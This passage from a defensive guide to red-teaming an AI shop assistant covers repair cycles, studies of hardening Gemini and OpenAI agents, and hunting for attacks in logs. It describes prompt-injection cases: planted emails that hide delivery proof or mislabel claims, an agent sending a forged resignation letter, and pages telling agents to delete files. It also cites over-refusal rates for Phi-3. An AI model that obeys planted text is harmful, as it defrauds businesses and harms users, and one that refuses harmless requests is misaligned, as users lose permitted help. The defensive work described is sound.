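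The students judged for themselves whether an attack had succeeded. In assisted attempts, they could see a flagging agent's assessment as they decided, so some of the increase may come from a change in judgement. The agent flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, but the students counted only 51 as successes. Even so, they entered the same failure category as the agent for 96% of the attempts it flagged. They also rated 43% of assisted attempts as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of unassisted ones. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which were assisted, which would separate better attacks from more generous scoring.

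The reports are a clearer sign that people stopped checking. Of 160 reports the agent drafted, the students submitted 150 unchanged. A company would be wrong to count this as human review. The students had little reason to edit in a 12-minute exercise, and professionals might take more care, but they might not if they were tired and had hundreds of findings to review.

The agent's suggestions for attacks had more mixed effects. Some students said it gave them ideas they wouldn't have had. Six described being drawn towards its style, including one who noticed that their own messages had started to resemble its suggestions. As an easy precaution, the shop can have testers write down their own ideas before they open the tool. Testers can also label a sample of replies before seeing the tool's verdicts, and the shop can use those labels to measure the judge's errors.

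Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online commerce. One described how the job had changed: "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." The practitioners wanted to know how recent an agent's attack methods were and why it had suggested a particular message. One worried that generated messages would all tend towards the average. A team that relies on a testing agent therefore has another system to maintain and test.

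### Strain on testers and the loss of junior work

Red teamers may spend hours reading threats, descriptions of abuse or advice on suicide. Ren and colleagues found that most of their interviewees' employers offered no formal psychological support. One tester said their company gave some guidance in meetings but left staff responsible for their own mental health. Labelling images and videos was especially hard.

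The burden was also uneven in one team, where men who objected to reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. Managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Only 2 of the 17 interviewees were women, so the study can't show how common this is.

Tools can reduce testers' exposure to disturbing material. A judge can clear harmless replies, and software can blur an image until the tester needs to see it. But one interviewee pointed out that someone has to label disturbing examples before a judge can learn to recognise them. If the tool removes all the easy cases, reviewers may also see a higher proportion of upsetting material in the rest. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting testers step away when they need to and providing mental health support. The shop's hunters will mostly read about parcels, but they should have the same right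 to stop when they test conversations with distressed customers.

Automation could create a different problem for the profession if it takes over the tasks beginners learn from. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, compare red teaming with content moderation, which involves removing harmful posts from online platforms. They argue that companies automated moderation to handle more posts at lower cost, and expected the remaining moderators to keep up without better support. Many moderators left, and some sued. Automated filters also flagged acceptable posts, which gave moderators more to review.

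Zhang and colleagues want tools that build testers' skills, for example by introducing trainees to disturbing material in stages or producing variants of a prompt that an expert wrote. Their essay argues from a neighbouring field and doesn't measure any loss of skill among red teamers. The concern is still reasonable, because many people doing this work are beginners. One team in Ren and colleagues' study consisted of four part-time interns. If a tool writes the variants and reads the replies, beginners may never learn to notice when the tool is wrong.

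The student study contains hints that using the tool could help or hinder learning. One participant found it easier to invent attacks after seeing the agent's examples, but another spent little time thinking about the reports the agent drafted. Park and colleagues didn't test the students again later without the tool, so we don't know whether they learned anything. Until someone runs that test, the shop could have junior testers work on one harm by hand in each round and then compare their results with the tool's. This takes some time, but it also checks whether the tool is missing anything.

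### Who should do each task

| Task | Who | How to divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms | Person | The owner and hunters decide, and may use a tool's list to check for omissions. |
| Writing variants | Both | A person supplies the first idea, and a tool rewords, translates or encodes it. |
| Running attempts | Tool | A person sets the limits, watches for a stop signal and records any tests the tool refuses to run. |
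| Judging clear results | Tool | A program looks for a marker or a refund, and a person checks a sample. |
| Judging specialist, cultural or distressing cases | Person | Someone with the relevant knowledge decides, and a tool may sort the replies first. |
| Chaining weaknesses | Both | A person and an agent search separately in the sealed copy, then compare results. |
| Deciding severity | Person | A tool can put findings in a rough order, but the owner decides what the damage would be. |
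| Writing up findings | Both | A tool fills in the counts and conditions, and a person writes the harm and severity without a draft. |

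## Repairing the weakness and testing again

The shop's developers now have to fix the approval-queue weakness, in which one email keeps the courier's proof of delivery out of the summary that staff read. Blocking that exact email would be quick but would barely help, because a customer could easily reword it. A lasting repair has to remove the cause or limit what the shop loses when the assistant obeys an attacker. It must also let honest customers get their refunds.

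### One round of the break-fix cycle

A break-fix cycle repeats the same round until the owner decides to stop:

1. Reproduce the finding. A developer who did not write the attack runs it on the current version. Otherwise nobody can tell a successful repair from an attack that had already stopped working.
2. Find the cause, by changing one component at a time and measuring the success rate.
3. Choose a repair, and add a second one if the first could fail. The owners of the outdated video component that Microsoft tested both updated it and isolated it.
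4. Retest with the original attack, then with new attacks aimed at the repair.
5. Check that normal use still works, on honest requests chosen before the repair.
6. Keep the original attack as a regression test.

The owner should decide in advance how much a repair may disrupt normal use, because a team that has just spent a week on a repair will be tempted to accept whatever disruption it causes. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk about a filter for harmful prompts, describes putting a retrained filter into service only if it still detects attacks as well as before and its false alarms stay within a set limit.

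In purple teaming, hunters and developers work side by side, so a hunter can attack a repair the same day a developer tries it, whereas developers often act on a hunters' report weeks later. Working together also makes the cause of a weakness easier to find, since the hunter knows what the attack did and the developer knows how the component works. But the two groups may start to think alike, and a hunter who helped design a repair may test only the weaknesses discussed with the developers. The organization can guard against this by giving the repaired version to a tester who took no part in the repair, and by keeping its private set of attacks away from the developers.

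Microsoft kept the two groups apart when it used a break-fix cycle on Phi-3, a family of small language models it released in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes five stages: assembling safety examples, training on them, running automated evaluations to pick the best versions, giving those to an independent red team, and using the results to plan the next round of training. After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. This is good evidence that the training worked against those prompts, but weaker evidence that it would work against new ones, because the red team's feedback had helped shape the training examples.

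The finished models also refused many harmless prompts. On XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 26.4% of the harmless ones. Microsoft describes a trade-off between the two rates, but it was much less severe for some models than for others. Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

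### What each kind of repair rests on

Developers can choose from six kinds of repair. The table starts with those that depend least on the model's judgement.

| Repair | Example in the shop | What protects the shop if the model obeys an attacker | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a capability or permission | The assistant can reply only to the address on the customer's account | It has no means of writing to anyone else | Customers who want a reply sent elsewhere must ask staff |
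| Fixed rule outside the model | Software limits each customer's automatic refunds to £200 a month | The rule still applies, whatever the email contained | Some honest customers exceed the limit |
| Isolation | One model reads the email and fills in a form, and another, which sees only the form, uses the tools | Hostile text never reaches the model with the tools, though it can put false entries in the form | Unusual requests don't fit the form |
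| Filtering | A program discards emails that look like injections | Nothing, once an email gets past the filter | Some honest emails disappear |
| Changed prompt | The developers tell the assistant always to mention the delivery record | Nothing | Usually small, though a strict instruction can block legitimate requests |
| Retraining | The supplier trains the model to ignore attacks that worked | Nothing | The model may become too cautious, and the shop has to wait for its supplier |

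The first two repairs limit the damage because they act after the model has made its decision. If an attacker's email persuades the model to pay £5,000, the payment limit still applies, because the software that enforces it never reads the email. The last three repairs are meant to stop the model from making the wrong decision, so they stop working once an attacker finds wording that gets past them.

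Fixed rules can still fail if they rely on false information. A rule that sends replies only to the customer's own address doesn't protect the customer if a stranger can change that address, as happened with Meta's support assistant. A rule also has to run every time. Microsoft advises against letting the model decide when to request human approval, since attackers can influence that decision. The software should request approval whenever an action meets a set condition.

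*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared several of these repairs on the same tasks. In AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, it ran five fixed attacks from earlier research against agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, trying each attack on 420 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

| Defence | Kind of repair | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed during attacks | User tasks completed without attacks |
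|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt that marks outside text | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | Prompt that repeats the user's request after outside text | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | Isolation | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | Retraining | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

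The filters did little harm when there was no attack, but when one arrived they discarded the whole document or email, including the information the user needed. CaMeL has one model write a plan from the user's request alone, while a second model without tools reads the outside text. This blocks nearly all attacks, but the agent struggles when the right next step depends on that text.

Retraining comes last in the first table but first in this one because the first table covers what happens after an attack succeeds, while this one shows how often fixed attacks succeeded. None of the defences tested removed a permission or limited a payment, and PIPETTE is the researchers' own method. Attack programs that could revise their text over about 250 tries still hijacked PIPETTE's agents in up to 10% of a set of difficult tasks. A supplier has good reason to retrain its model, but the shop still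 has good reason to keep its refund limit.

### Two rounds on the shop's assistant

In the invented shop, a developer begins round one by rerunning the hunters' email on the full copy, five times for each of the 20 test claims. The assistant omits the proof of delivery from 8 of the 100 summaries, close to the 9% that the hunters measured on the partial replica. The developer then removes the customer's email from the prompt and has the assistant summarise only the order and the courier's record. The proof now appears in all 100 summaries. The assistant evidently makes the error when it reads the customer's text and the courier's record together, and staff have no second account to check its summary against.

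The finance manager proposes a fixed rule that refuses every refund over £100 if the courier recorded a delivery. It takes an hour to write and stops the attack in all 300 runs. The developers then try 60 honest claims, modelled on those the shop received last year. The software passes all 36 claims for parcels that never arrived. It refuses the other 24, which are for broken or wrong items, because the courier did deliver those parcels. The shop drops the rule because it would refuse 40% of honest claims to stop an attack that works 9% of the time.

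The replacement leaves the decision to staff. The software copies the courier's record into the approval queue, next to the summary, where the assistant can't change it. The original email still makes the assistant omit the proof from 26 of 300 summaries, but the record appears on the screen in all 300 cases. All 60 honest claims reach the queue. Reading each record takes about five seconds, or about five minutes an hour for an employee who handles 60 cases in that time.

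The record is useful only if people look at it, so the shop asks four employees to work through a mixed batch of cases on the full copy at their normal speed. They approve 31 of 40 false claims when they see only a misleading summary, and 5 of 40 similar claims when they also see the record.

In round two, a tester who took no part in the repair gets 300 attempts to defeat it. She finds an email that makes the assistant describe a missing parcel as damaged goods. Damaged goods are expected to have a delivery record, so the record no longer makes anyone suspicious. On 20 new claims, run 15 times each, the false description appears in 21 of 300 summaries, or 7%. This time the attack works because the assistant chooses the reason for the refund.

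The shop adds a rule that its software pays large refunds for damaged or wrong goods only after the warehouse has scanned the returned item. The email still changes the description in 19 of 300 runs, but none of these leads to a payment because no item has been returned. Of the 24 honest claims for damaged or wrong goods, 22 succeed, though they take about four days longer than before and cost the shop £4 each in postage. The other two are for broken glass, which customers shouldn't post, so the shop lets a supervisor waive the return after looking at photos. This gives dishonest customers a new path, so the hunters add it to the map and test it next.

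A customer can still send back an empty box, as some did before the shop had an assistant. But the two repairs have changed what a planted email can achieve, even though the model is about as easy to mislead as before. The repairs are also easier to verify than a change to the model. With 300 clean runs, the hunters could show only that a model's failure rate was below about 1%, but a developer can read the payment rule and check that every refund must pass through it. The shop keeps both emails and the 60 honest claims as regression tests.

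### Google's work on Gemini

The shop relies on its supplier for any retraining. Google DeepMind's account of hardening Gemini shows how much retraining can achieve and how easily a supplier could overestimate its effect.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks that Google DeepMind had run on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. In a typical test, a user mentions a passport number and later asks for a summary of an email or calendar event. The attacker has planted text in that email or event to make Gemini send them the number, without knowing what the user has said. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, in every setting, at least one of three attack programs succeeded in over 70% of the test conversations. Producing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

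The team used these programs to generate thousands of successful attacks. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on the attacks, each paired with a response that ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked. They left some tools, including the calendar, out of the training to see whether what the model learned would carry over to them.

On 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The results were much less encouraging when the team developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. One program, which writes branching variants of an attack and keeps the most promising, succeeded 94.6% of the time through the calendar, compared with 100% before the training. Its success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% through email, a tool that the training had included. Another program, which adds random-looking characters, dropped from 98.6% to zero on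 the calendar. The training had worked much better against gibberish than against fluent text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's robustness without the new attacks.

They then added a warning to the end of the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information. The success rate of the strongest calendar attack fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.0 had been 10.8%, so most of the protection in this test came from changing the prompt, which is in principle one of the weaker repairs. The warning worked so well partly because it named exactly the harm that the test measured. It could also stop a user from sending a passport number to a travel agent, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it would do worse against multi-step attacks.

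Retraining did not noticeably reduce Gemini's general abilities, which contradicts the belief that retraining always does so. Later versions have improved further, but persistent attackers could still hijack Gemini 4 Argon in the 2026 experiment that used groups of attacking agents.

### OpenAI's work on Atlas and GPT-Red

OpenAI faces a harder version of the shop's problem with ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose agent can read any web page and click and type for the user. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal demonstration in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

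OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to attack the agent, rewarding it for success, and then trained new versions of the agent against the attacks that model found. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it prioritizes attacks that currently work. According to TechInformed, the December 2025 update followed the discovery of a new class of attack and combined a retrained model with tighter safeguards around it.

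OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, also called GPT-Red, that the company had developed by July 2026. GPT-Red trains alongside a group of defending models. It gets a reward when it makes a defender fail, and the defenders get one when they resist and finish the user's task, so they aren't rewarded for refusing everything. In a reconstruction of an earlier prompt injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios. Human testers had succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

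OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. A trick that imitates the model's own reasoning worked on GPT-5.1 over 95% of the time, but on the new model less than 10% of the time. The new model wrongly refused legitimate requests as often as before.

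GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05% of attempts. GPT-Red helped to train the model, so this figure probably understates how often a different attacker could succeed. About 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still succeeded, and The Decoder points out that successes accumulate over many attempts.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the machine's agent to cancel another customer's order and cut the price of an item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed. This price floor capped the loss on each sale even though the agent had been deceived, but no similar limit protected the other customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

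### PIPETTE and the problem of duplicate attacks

Both companies retrain their models on large numbers of successful attacks, which assumes that the models can learn something new from them. He et al. tested this assumption on two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each tool trains a model to write prompt injections and rewards it when one works.

PISmith and RL-Hammer attacked Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of them and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The most successful attack worked on 19 of the 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

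He and his colleagues think the larger collection contained too many copies of the same few techniques. A model trained on many versions of one technique may learn to resist that technique and little else. One technique is to tell the agent that the user's task is already complete and then give it another. Once this works, a tool can earn rewards by repeating it on every task. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

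To count techniques instead of wordings, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a short dictionary of basic techniques. Another model used the dictionary to score how fully the known techniques explained an attack, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, the techniques in RL-Hammer's collection scored only about 0.2 on attacks from outside the study, and the score soon stopped rising. PISmith's collection also stopped improving early.

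Their own tool, PIPETTE, gives the attacking model an extra reward for new techniques:

extra reward = success × (1 − explained score)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A working attack that repeats a known technique gets almost no extra credit, and one that is half new gets 0.5. Nonsense gets no credit, however original it is. PIPETTE keeps rebuilding the dictionary, so a technique soon stops counting as new. Its collection reached a score of about 0.6.

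PIPETTE collected 8,299 attacks, more than either of the other tools, yet the model retrained on them in the same way failed in only 8 of the 40 tasks. That supports the idea that the problem was repetition rather than the size of the collection, but doesn't prove it, because the three collections differed in other ways and nobody has checked the model's judgements about techniques against human ones.

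The difference between 19 and 11 is also uncertain. If the two results came from separate samples of 40, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points. Both models faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might narrow that range, but it would need more than the published totals. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model. The rates therefore describe known weak spots rather than everyday use.

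The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method, in which the model copies recorded good behaviour. The larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four combinations. But the differences outside the original comparison were small: 11 failures with the larger collection against 10 with the smaller, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6. The claim that more attacks made a weaker defence therefore depends mostly on the original comparison. The results better support the more cautious conclusion that thousands of extra attacks brought no clear benefit.

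Retraining sometimes made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. The Llama model completed 39 of 97 tasks that contained no attack before retraining, but only 15 after it was trained to copy good behaviour on RL-Hammer's collection. Abandoning so many tasks also gives an attacker fewer openings, which partly explains the model's low hijacking rate.

PIPETTE's second half is designed to make the agent resist attacks without the usual loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It trains the agent to check whether the text it has just read contains an instruction, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. Because the hostile text is known during training, the software can also reward individual words that lead towards the user's task and penalise those that lead towards the attacker's. With the full method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 before.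 The three extra tasks could easily be luck, but there is no sign of the usual loss.

The full method also held up fairly well against attack programs that revised their text over about 250 tries. On the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger program succeeded on 4 of the 40 tasks, down from 37. But the model that wrote those attacks was small and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. The study also covered only one round, without retraining the repaired model on new attacks against it.

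The shop can use the main idea without training anything. If its hunters find 50 successful emails, the developers should group them by how they work before drawing conclusions from the number or planning repairs, because 50 versions of "this claim has already been approved" count as one finding. A retest should then include several techniques.

### When to stop

No number of rounds can prove that an application is safe. OpenAI, for example, wrote in December that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The practical aim, which Bullwinkel and colleagues set, is therefore to make an attack cost more than it earns.

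For an attacker motivated by money, this is a simple calculation. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings in G, attacking pays on average as long as

p × G > c

Before the repairs, the shop's assistant left out the proof of delivery 9% of the time, and staff approved about three-quarters of the resulting claims, so p was about 7%. With a refund of £300, each email was worth about £21 to a dishonest customer. If retraining made the email twenty times less likely to work, it would still be worth about £1, and sending it costs almost nothing. Lowering the success rate is rarely enough when attempts are this cheap. The shop needs repairs that make each attempt expensive or reduce what a success pays, and requiring the customer to return the goods does both.

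Attackers' costs are also falling. Shi and colleagues spent $10 to produce a text that worked in nearly every conversation they tried it on, so an attacker could reuse it on thousands of people. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes web pages with complete payment instructions for any agent able to pay. It also describes templates shared between sites, which suggest that some attackers already use common tools. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, but others will build something similar. A repair that makes an attack unprofitable this year may not do so next year. A cautious owner can set the attacker's cost, c, to zero and see which protections remain.

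Defenders can sometimes make attacks harder again. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Tracebit planted text in decoy passwords to trigger the safety training of attacking AI agents. Agents reached at least one of their goals in 91% of runs without the text and 15% with it. But the test used widely available models, and an attacker could switch to one without safety training.

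The economic argument is weakest where the harm is permanent, because it compares the attacker's cost with the attacker's gain and leaves out the victim's loss. Someone with a grudge may delete a stranger's files or send a resignation letter in the stranger's name without gaining anything from it. Google searched the web and found planted text that instructed agents to delete all the files on a user's machine, which would earn its author nothing. A customer's violent former partner might spend far more to get the customer's address than an ordinary thief would.

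For harms like these, the owner should assume that an attack will eventually work and decide whether the result would be tolerable. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse or that could do more damage. The shop could let the assistant correct a typing error in an order on its own, require an employee's approval before it cancels an order, and block it from deleting customer accounts.

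The shop can reasonably stop testing refunds once a new tester has spent the agreed budget without finding an attack that pays, honest claims still succeed, and the owner has accepted the remaining losses in writing. Addresses need a different standard, since a leak can't be undone. Even if the hunters spend another week without getting an address, the shop shouldn't rely on the assistant to keep addresses private. The order lookup should return only the logged-in customer's orders. Until the developers build that, the assistant should have no access to addresses, and customers who want to change one will have to wait for a person.

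## Continuing the search after release

The shop's repairs worked for one combination of model, prompt, data and tools, and one of these will eventually change. Human testers can't attack the assistant around the clock, so "continuous" testing here means running saved tests on every change, bringing in testers for a deeper exercise twice a year, and searching live records in between for signs that someone else has found a weakness first.

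### Matching the test to the change

NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on securing machine and AI identities, says that events, rather than a schedule, usually trigger continuous red teaming. It suggests asking whether anyone has tested the agent since its last important change. The model's supplier, rather than the team, may have made that change. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* lists supplier updates among the causes of altered behaviour.

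A change of model deserves the most attention. In December 2026, the contest organiser Gray Swan published results for 15 indirect prompt injection attacks on a range of models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports compromise rates of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A change of setting can matter too. When Cisco switched on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell from 88.3% to 43.5%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. If a shop switched that mode off to save money, the rate would presumably rise.

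The shop can test at three levels. A quick test reruns the saved attacks and honest claims, a focused test adds new attacks on whatever changed, and a full test gives a tester a fresh budget for every high-ranked harm.

| Event | Depth | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Developers reword the prompt | Quick | Reruns the saved tests before release |
| The model or one of its settings changes | Full | Looks for new attacks and checks the automated judge against newly labelled replies |
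| The assistant gets a new tool, or a tool's description changes | Focused | Redraws the map and attacks every path through the tool |
| The assistant gets a new data source | Focused | Finds out who can write to it, then plants text there |
| The assistant gets a new permission | Focused, or full if the harm would be permanent | Assumes that the model obeys an attacker and works out the worst use of the permission |
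| Someone publishes a new attack | Focused | Tries the technique through each source and searches past records for it |
| Nothing has changed for a week | Quick | Checks whether the supplier has altered the model without notice |

The quick test tries each of two saved emails five times on each of 20 claims, which makes 200 runs. Running the 60 honest claims once each brings the total to 260. The hunters' earlier tests cost about 10p a run, so the quick test costs about £26.

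The shop also has to decide which results would block a release. Cisco recommends a further safety review if the success rate of the most effective injections rises by more than three percentage points. That threshold needs a lot of runs. Suppose an attack works 9% of the time both before and after a change, and the shop makes 300 independent attempts on each version. The standard error of the difference is

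√(2 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 300)

or about 2.3 points, so roughly one harmless change in ten would appear to make the assistant at least three points worse. With 1,000 attempts on each version, that falls to about one in a hundred. Fixed rules are easier to judge. If the software pays for a "damaged" item that the warehouse never scanned, one failure is enough to stop the release.

The twice-yearly exercise is meant to find problems that tests of individual changes would miss. The shop might raise its refund limit in March, let the assistant read chat messages in May and give staff more cases per hour in June. Each change could pass its own test even though together they make fraud much easier. The testers should therefore redraw the map from scratch, and at least one of them should be new to the application.

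### The records a hunter needs

Hunting in production records is only possible if someone decided beforehand to keep them.

| Record | What a hunter can learn from it | A common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which email or photo contained planted text | The log keeps only the text that a person would see |
| Retrieved documents | Which help page or customer note the model read | The software adds the document to the prompt without logging it |
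| Tool calls | Which order the assistant opened, and where it sent a reply or payment | The log names the tool but omits the details of the call |
| Identities | Which customer or employee was behind an action | Everything appears under the assistant's own account |
| Whole sessions | What happened before and after a suspicious step | Each email gets a new session number |
| Versions | Which model and prompt were in use | Nobody recorded the change |

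Default settings leave some of these gaps open. Zenity Labs' *Threat actors are already scanning for your AI deployments and middleware* reports that Amazon's AgentCore platform doesn't automatically log the IP addresses of an application's users, and that Microsoft's equivalent records them as 0.0.0.0 unless the developer changes the configuration. Microsoft's Defender security product also doesn't collect detailed records of agents' actions until customers enable a separate connector.

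Retrieved documents are easy to miss when logging. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found that the log showed the retrieval of a planted memory in all 80 successful attacks where the agent fetched it with a tool, but in none of the 141 where the surrounding software put it into the prompt. The attacks came from only a few distinct scenarios, so Leong treats the numbers as indicative, but the difference clearly arose because nobody had logged what the software did. The shop has this problem with its customer notes, which its software adds to the prompt whenever a customer writes again. Standard logging formats have a type of entry for such retrievals, so the repair is fairly simple.

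Privacy, however, is a reason to log less. Data protection law in the UK and the EU allows organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. Customers' emails contain home addresses, and sometimes an account of the illness or death that made someone miss a returns deadline, so a log detailed enough to satisfy every hunter would also be valuable to thieves.

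The shop compromises by keeping the full text of emails for 90 days, and amounts, times, tool calls and the assistant's summaries for a year. In the older records, it replaces each name and address with a code, using a secret key so that the same address always produces the same code. A hunter needs a written reason to open an email, and can preserve it beyond 90 days only as part of a case. Under this policy, the early emails in a slow attack may be gone by the time anyone looks for them.

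### Hunting for the refund attack

The hunters had shown that planted text could keep the courier's proof of delivery out of a refund summary. A customer may have discovered this before the repair, so the shop can hunt for signs that one did.

The hypothesis is that at least one customer obtained a refund of more than £100 by getting the assistant to omit the proof. It came from the shop's own finding, but a hypothesis can also come from a published attack. Zenity Labs started from a report by the security company GreyNoise, which had observed outsiders probing AI applications between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, the probes were meant to make applications contact web addresses that the senders were watching. Zenity Labs turned this into a search for outgoing requests to unfamiliar addresses, and then for the sessions that had made them.

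**Hunters need to decide what trace the attack would leave.** Their own email is a poor guide, because a customer could word the same trick in many ways. *From Packets to Intent*, a conference talk (Tel-Vered, 2026), showed how a rule that looked for requests to list all users or accounts missed the same request when it was misspelled, reworded, or written in Spanish or Japanese. Tel-Vered, who works for Zenity, prefers to search with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In the shop, an embedding search would also return messages from many honest customers who mention their courier. The effect of the attack is a better trace. The courier recorded a delivery, but the summary that staff saw doesn't contain the delivery number.

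**The hunters check whether the trace is logged.** The shop has six months of summaries and courier records from before the repair, but it has emails for only the last three of those months and no record of which customer notes the assistant read. The hunters can therefore find omissions but can't always explain them. They ask the developers to start logging the notes.

In those six months, staff received 4,800 requests for large refunds on parcels that the courier had recorded as delivered. The proof of delivery is missing from 61 of the summaries. In the hunters' earlier test, the assistant omitted the proof 1% of the time without any planted text, so ordinary mistakes would account for about 48 of the 61.

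The hunters then group the requests by the coded delivery address. One address has seven requests from four customer accounts, and four of the seven summaries lack the number. If each omission were an independent accident with a 1% chance, the probability of at least four in seven would be about one in three million. Even across the shop's few thousand addresses, coincidence is a very poor explanation. Two of the four emails still exist, and both contain instructions, invisible on screen, for how the assistant should describe the delivery. Staff had approved three of the four refunds, worth £740 in total. The hunters also read the 26 surviving emails behind the other omissions and find nothing planted in them.

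**The result can become an alert or a test.** The shop adds an alert for when the same address or payment card has more than two large claims on delivered parcels within 90 days. On the old records, it would have produced 23 alerts in six months, about one a week, which a supervisor can manage. The hunters also add a regression test in which several accounts take turns. If they had found nothing, they would still have saved the search and run it again later. Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* similarly recommends building a library of searches and turning the useful ones into automatic detection rules.

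Grouping the records mattered more here than counting suspicious events. Tel-Vered's talk included a similar example, a simulated hunt. It began with 15 million messages probing what a company's agents could do, and narrowed them to about 2,000 cases in which someone had looked up an account's money-laundering records and then deleted them. The busiest user was a legitimate fraud checker, while the culprit was a receptionist with no authority to delete anything. Because the data were invented, the simulation illustrates the method but can't show how well it works.

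An AI agent could do some of this work. The Cisco Talos post that redefined hunting as "reasoning-driven" recommends starting with hunts that people have run before but never managed to automate fully. It also recommends giving the agent no more access than the most junior hunter has, having it advise before it is allowed to act, and leaving people to choose what to hunt for. The post warns that AI systems tend to accept what they read as true, which is a serious weakness in the shop's case because the evidence consists of emails written to deceive an AI system.

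### Attacks that appear only across a session

A supervisor reading any one of the four emails could not have known that the same household was behind them all. The same difficulty arises within one conversation. Microsoft found that attacks that built up gradually over a session were highly effective, and that most of the systems its red team tested could not analyse a full session.

*A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) names some patterns a hunter can look for. In "privilege drift", an agent moves step by step from low-risk tools to high-risk ones. In a "staged burst", it reads several sensitive items in quick succession and then sends one message. For example, the shop's assistant might look up three orders and then answer one email. It has permission for each lookup and for the reply, so a check on individual actions would pass them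 all. An honest customer with three late parcels would produce the same pattern, so the hunter would need to know who owned the orders.

The hardest attacks to detect extend over many sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces two sets of 54 scenarios for testing detectors, some harmless and some containing attacks. In the first set, pieces of an attack were scattered among ordinary messages. The second included attacks reworded so that no single session looked suspicious. One detector judged each session separately, and another gave a language model the complete log at once. Both had detection rates on the second set that were only about half their rates on the first, even though the complete log fitted easily into the model's input. A third detector, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments seen so far, did best on both sets.

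Azarafrooz works for a security company and designed the winning method. The study used one family of models and first-draft prompts, so it doesn't settle which detector to buy. It does suggest that a team shouldn't expect to find slow attacks by pasting its whole log into a language model. Azarafrooz also warns that harmless-looking messages from different sessions can combine into a prompt injection against the model reading the log.

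To detect slow attacks, the shop has to connect its records across sessions. It needs to use the same code for the same customer, card or address in every session, and to record the order of events. When the assistant writes a customer note, the log should also record which email the information came from, so that a hunter can trace a misleading note back to its source. Connecting records makes them more intrusive, so the shop does it only for refunds and account changes.

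### Reports from outsiders

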